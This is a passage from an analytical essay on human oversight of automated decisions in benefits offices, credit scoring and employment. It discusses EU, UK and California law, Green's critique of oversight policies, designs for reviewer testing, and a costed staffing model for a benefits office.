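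The EU's Court of Justice rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If the scoring hadn't counted as a decision, neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated it. The EU court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to settle whether national law authorised the scoring. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that an agency claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides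 how much the person may see.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the SCHUFA ruling rests on a finding of fact about what lenders do. The same score could therefore count as a decision at a bank that always follows it, but only as evidence at a bank that often doesn't. The Dane County judge rejected the tool's recommendation in about a quarter of cases, so it would be hard to argue that the tool was deciding. It is less clear who decides when a referee signs 99 drafts in 100. The SCHUFA judgment concerned two separate companies, and it is uncertain whether courts will apply its reasoning when the draft and the signature come from the same agency.

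### Supervisors under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the final decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Nowak notes that a system an aid charity uses to make decisions about its own caseload falls into that category only if the charity acts on a public authority's behalf.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Under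 other provisions, people must be told when a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, and they can ask for an explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision.

Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Skitka's students knew their aid could fail, and the doctors in Pakistan had all been trained to use AI, but wrong advice still misled both groups. Support could include enough time to read a file, but neither article specifies how much.

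These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An EU benefits office that buys a tool in late 2026 has more than a year before the Act requires it to appoint a competent overseer, though Article 22 already applies.

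### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22 by rewriting part of the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Since 5 February 2026, organisations there have generally been free to make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards (Lewis Silkin, 2026). A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must tell the person about such a decision and let her make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data, so an office that handles disability claims has less freedom than one that handles parking permits.

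An organisation that has a person glance at each decision can claim that the safeguards don't apply. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers. Many said their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement, Inside Privacy reports. In those cases, nobody has properly considered the applicant, and the employer doesn't think it owes her a human review.

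A consultation on new guidance closed in May 2026 (ICO, 2026). With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. They could use this power either to rule out two-minute reviews or to accept them as meaningful.

California's narrower law deals with part of this problem. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a term the law doesn't define, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

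The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and labels an employee a chronic absentee. A reviewer who learns from her file that she was on protected leave must discard the label. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel records and interviews. If the warehouse worker had lost her job this way, a reviewer who checked only her timecards would have confirmed that she missed three shifts.

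An employee dismissed in this way gets a written notice and can ask for a description of her data. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the new law. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

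| Rule | Who must supervise | Supervisor's powers | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation, if the person asks | Not spelled out in the article | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, a chance to contest, information about the logic |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed) | Competent, trained people whom the organisation appoints | To disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system | Notice and an explanation, under other articles |
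| UK rules since February 2026 | Someone at the organisation, if the person asks | Not spelled out in the text | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, a chance to contest |
| California's SB 947 (from July 2027) | A human, whenever the employer relies primarily on the system | To block use of an output that can't be corroborated | Notice after the decision, a named contact, a description of her data |

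None of these rules requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. He argues that the policies wrongly assume people can do the oversight required, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. The safeguard therefore fails, and it also does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the reviewer.

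A legislature might refuse to let a tool with a 10 per cent error rate decide appeals alone, but approve it once the agency promises that a referee will check every draft ruling. If the referees catch 30 per cent of the errors and spoil no good drafts, 7 per cent of rulings will still be wrong. The promise will have won approval for the tool while leaving most of the errors that worried the legislature. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, similarly warn that overseers without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they create a false sense of legitimacy.

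Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Nevada could have produced such evidence by testing referees on a few hundred closed appeals, some with deliberately wrong drafts, and allowing them their normal amount of time for each.

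One objection to this kind of test is that existing officials do not have to pass it. Some of New York's bail judges made systematic mistakes, and a rule that tests only the proposed procedure would leave such mistakes unexamined. Agencies could meet this objection by testing the current procedure too, which would cost more but allow a fair comparison.

Approval by elected politicians can also do little to protect people on benefits. Australian ministers approved Robodebt, but they might have found the scheme harder to defend if the department had been required to publish its own analysis of debts based on averaged income.

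Testing reviewers before a system is adopted measures them at their most alert. The results are a poor guide to how the same people will perform after three years of signing drafts, so an agency would have to keep testing.

Green's claim about people's abilities also seems too general. The screeners in Allegheny County noticed wrong scores because they had the caller's account and the family's records. This weakens the case for giving up on reviewers, but it supports his demand for evidence, since the same instruction to "review the output" worked in one office and failed in others. A reviewer who rarely catches an error may still be useful as the person who must answer to the claimant, provided the agency doesn't also present her as protection against mistakes.

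### Making reviewers look

An office can ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's. They then have a view to compare with the output, and the office has a record of what they thought without it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this kind of design reduced over-reliance. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore raises both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, so it suits an office whose reviewers know things the system doesn't. The radiologists who answered first took no longer than those who saw the AI's answer immediately, but a reviewer who had been signing drafts unread would take much longer.

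Planting known errors measures whether reviewers are looking. Airport security software does this by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. A benefits office could insert a draft refusal that contradicts a letter in the file, and stop it from going out if the reviewer signs it. If reviewers catch a share *h* of *n* planted errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*).

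Catching 35 of 50 gives a detection rate of 70 per cent, plus or minus 13 points. An override rate can't provide this information.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading benefit files is a different task, so the effect there may be smaller or larger. Planted cases take time away from real claimants, and they test only for mistakes that someone thought to plant. If managers use the results to punish reviewers, the reviewers will put their effort into spotting the fakes.

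Less direct evidence supports limiting the number of cases per reviewer. The main reason for a cap is to stop managers from treating every quiet month as spare capacity. The cap has to limit the system's output as well as each reviewer's caseload, so that when reviewers reach their limit, the office issues fewer refusals that week instead of reviewing each one faster. Cases will then queue unless the office pays for more staff.

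Offices should also log overrides without making them more work than signing. They could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases, though this would slow down the easy approvals. Later checks on a sample can then show whether more than half of the overrides were correct. The log may also reveal a bad rule. If officers keep making exceptions for cleaners who worked overtime, as in Leila's case, somebody should look at the income limit. No one seems to have tested how much difference a penalty-free log makes, and staff will reasonably doubt that it is penalty-free if managers can see their names in it.

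Regular practice without the system is meant to prevent deskilling. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could mostly still scan instruments and handle the controls, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If officials are similar, a referee will remember how to fill in a ruling long after she has lost her sense of when an employer's story is odd. She would therefore need to practise deciding whole cases, from the hearing to the reasons, and not just rehearse the procedure for a computer failure. The office could also compare these independent decisions with the system's output. Deciding cases this way takes longer, and if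 the system is more accurate than she is, some real claimants will get worse decisions unless a colleague checks her work.

### A system that can't refuse anyone

Another option is to let software assist with decisions but not turn anyone down. Nowak proposes this for humanitarian aid. His model, AllotNet, ranks households and "may build a queue for human review", but may not reject anyone on its own. A person sets the weights, can veto any recommendation, and can find out why a household ranks where it does because the model's main weights are readable. Nowak thinks automation should move fastest where a mistake means a wasted trip, and slowly where it means someone loses their aid.

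This concentrates reviewers' time on the decisions that can do the most harm. In a benefits office, software could pay straightforward claims the same day while officers read every proposed refusal. The office would overpay some people, so it should decide in advance not to reclaim money from those who told the truth. Otherwise, the automatic payments will leave them in debt.

The rule works less well when there isn't enough for everyone. If a charity can help 500 households and 800 are in the queue, the last 300 get nothing, even though no machine has rejected them. If staff work down the list in order, the system's ranking determines who misses out. To prevent this, someone would have to review a sample from the bottom of the queue and be able to move households up, though each one moved into the top 500 would displace another.

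AllotNet has not been tested on real allocation decisions. Nowak trained it on 5.6 million simulated sessions, for which he had set the right answers beforehand, and its planner came within 1 per cent of the best possible result. That shows the planner can fill a queue efficiently once someone has chosen what to value, but not that tired aid workers would veto the right recommendations.

### Reviewers and the people affected

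Ji argues that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system, and that researchers should also study whether the person judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. The warehouse worker knows that the hospital wrote a letter, but if the letter never reached the file, a reviewer cannot learn about it by reading the file more carefully.

Some researchers try to help affected people through *recourse*, which means telling them what they could change to get a different result. A bank might say that it would approve the loan if the applicant's debts were £500 lower. This is useful if the rule is sound and the facts are right. Leila's recourse, however, would be to work less overtime. Ji also objects that recourse starts only after someone else has settled what counts as a good outcome. *Contesting* a decision, by contrast, lets Leila argue that the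 office has misunderstood her income or that the rule is bad.

Appeals also reveal mistakes that an institution's staff have missed, but few people appeal. Very few of the UnitedHealth patients did, and people may be too ill or frightened to try, or may not know they can. Reviewers at least see the claims of people who would never complain.

An appeal is worth little unless the person hearing it can see the whole file, has no stake in the first decision and can reverse it. The rights to contest in the GDPR and the UK rules are mainly rights against the organisation that made the decision, so a colleague of the original decision-maker may hear the appeal. Payment should continue during the appeal where stopping it would do serious harm. The organisation also has to apply what it learns from appeals to similar cases, which the department behind Robodebt didn't do.

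The two arrangements catch different mistakes. Reviewers are better placed to find errors that show up in the file, especially for people who won't appeal, while claimants are better placed to notice what the file leaves out. Neither helps much when someone doesn't know about the decision, such as a patient whom hospital software never suggested for extra care. An outside audit can find such patients by comparing the software's scores with patients' actual health.

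### Tasks to keep with people

Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes that delegation is legitimate only if someone has authorised it, its scope is limited, and people can follow what the system did and why, can contest it, and keep the practical abilities they need to supervise. Mateescu had in mind people who hand tasks to their own software agents and can withdraw permission. A benefit claimant never gave permission, so the authorisation has to come from the public, which is one reason for Green's review before adoption.

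An institution has a strong reason not to delegate a decision to software if its reviewers could check only the output and the person affected couldn't discover or undo a mistake in time. Taking a child from her parents because of an unexplained score would be an example. But this can't be an absolute rule. A missed cardiac arrest can't be undone in time either, yet software that listens to emergency calls may still save lives, and tests against recorded outcomes can show whether it does better than operators alone.

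Such tests can't be used when the decision depends on a moral judgement, as it may in the warehouse worker's appeal or if Leila asks for mercy. A finding of fraud is partly factual, but it also condemns someone. Software can gather the documents for these decisions and point out contradictions, but a person who has heard the claimant should decide what this evidence means.

Some institutions should also refuse to delegate decisions because of their own circumstances, even if a better-run agency might reasonably use the same software. If an agency won't pay for enough review time, or can't say how it would cope without the system, it can't keep the promises that made delegation seem acceptable.

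### One office with 1,000 claims a week

Suppose a council's benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and has 12 officers, who each have 30 hours a week for casework, or 360 hours in total. The software pays 700 claims automatically, which the office has legal authority to do, and recommends refusing the other 300. These figures are invented, but they show how much staff time the measures would take.

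| Task | Cases a week | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusals, with the officer deciding before seeing the recommendation | 270 | 45 minutes | 202.5 |
| Proposed refusals that officers decide without the software | 30 | 60 minutes | 30 |
| Planted errors | 10 | 45 minutes | 7.5 |
| Random checks of automatic payments | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Appeals | Up to 30 | 2 hours | 60 |
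| Training, absence and discussion of overrides | – | – | 40 |
| **Total** | | | **360** |

Two officers hear only appeals and can reverse any refusal. The office caps the other ten at 35 files a week each, or seven a day. If a recession raised proposed refusals from 300 to 400, the extra 100 would take 75 hours. The office has only 40 hours to spare, so it would have to add two officers or pay some claimants provisionally while they waited.

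If one in ten of the 270 recommendations to refuse is wrong, officers who catch two-thirds of the 27 errors correct 18 and leave 9. If they also overturn 5 per cent of the 243 correct refusals, they pay about 12 people who don't qualify. The council would have to accept those payments in order to correct the 18 wrong refusals. If three of the nine people still wrongly refused appeal and win, six remain, or about 300 a year.

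An officer could reduce that number by phoning each claimant before refusing a claim and asking what is missing from the file. At ten minutes each, calls for the roughly 240 remaining refusals would take 40 hours, which is all of the office's spare time. This might be the best use of those hours, since the calls would reach people who never appeal, but it would leave no time for training.

Ten planted errors a week add up to 130 in three months. If officers catch 87 of them, the office's detection rate is about 67 per cent, give or take 8 points. Each officer would see only 13 planted cases, far too few to judge her by. The office should decide beforehand what it will do if the rate falls. For example, it could stop showing officers the recommendations if the rate drops below 50 per cent, until it finds out why.

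Deciding 1,000 claims by hand, at an hour each, would take 34 officers. This arrangement needs ten, plus the two who hear appeals, so the council still saves a good deal of money. If officers just signed each recommendation after two minutes, two of them could handle all 1,000, and a manager looking only at costs and override rates would see no reason to employ the others.

Even with all 12 officers, the office could decide only about a third of its claims by hand if the software failed. The council should plan for this before it signs the contract. It could keep paying existing claimants what they received the month before, and have the officers decide first-time claims.
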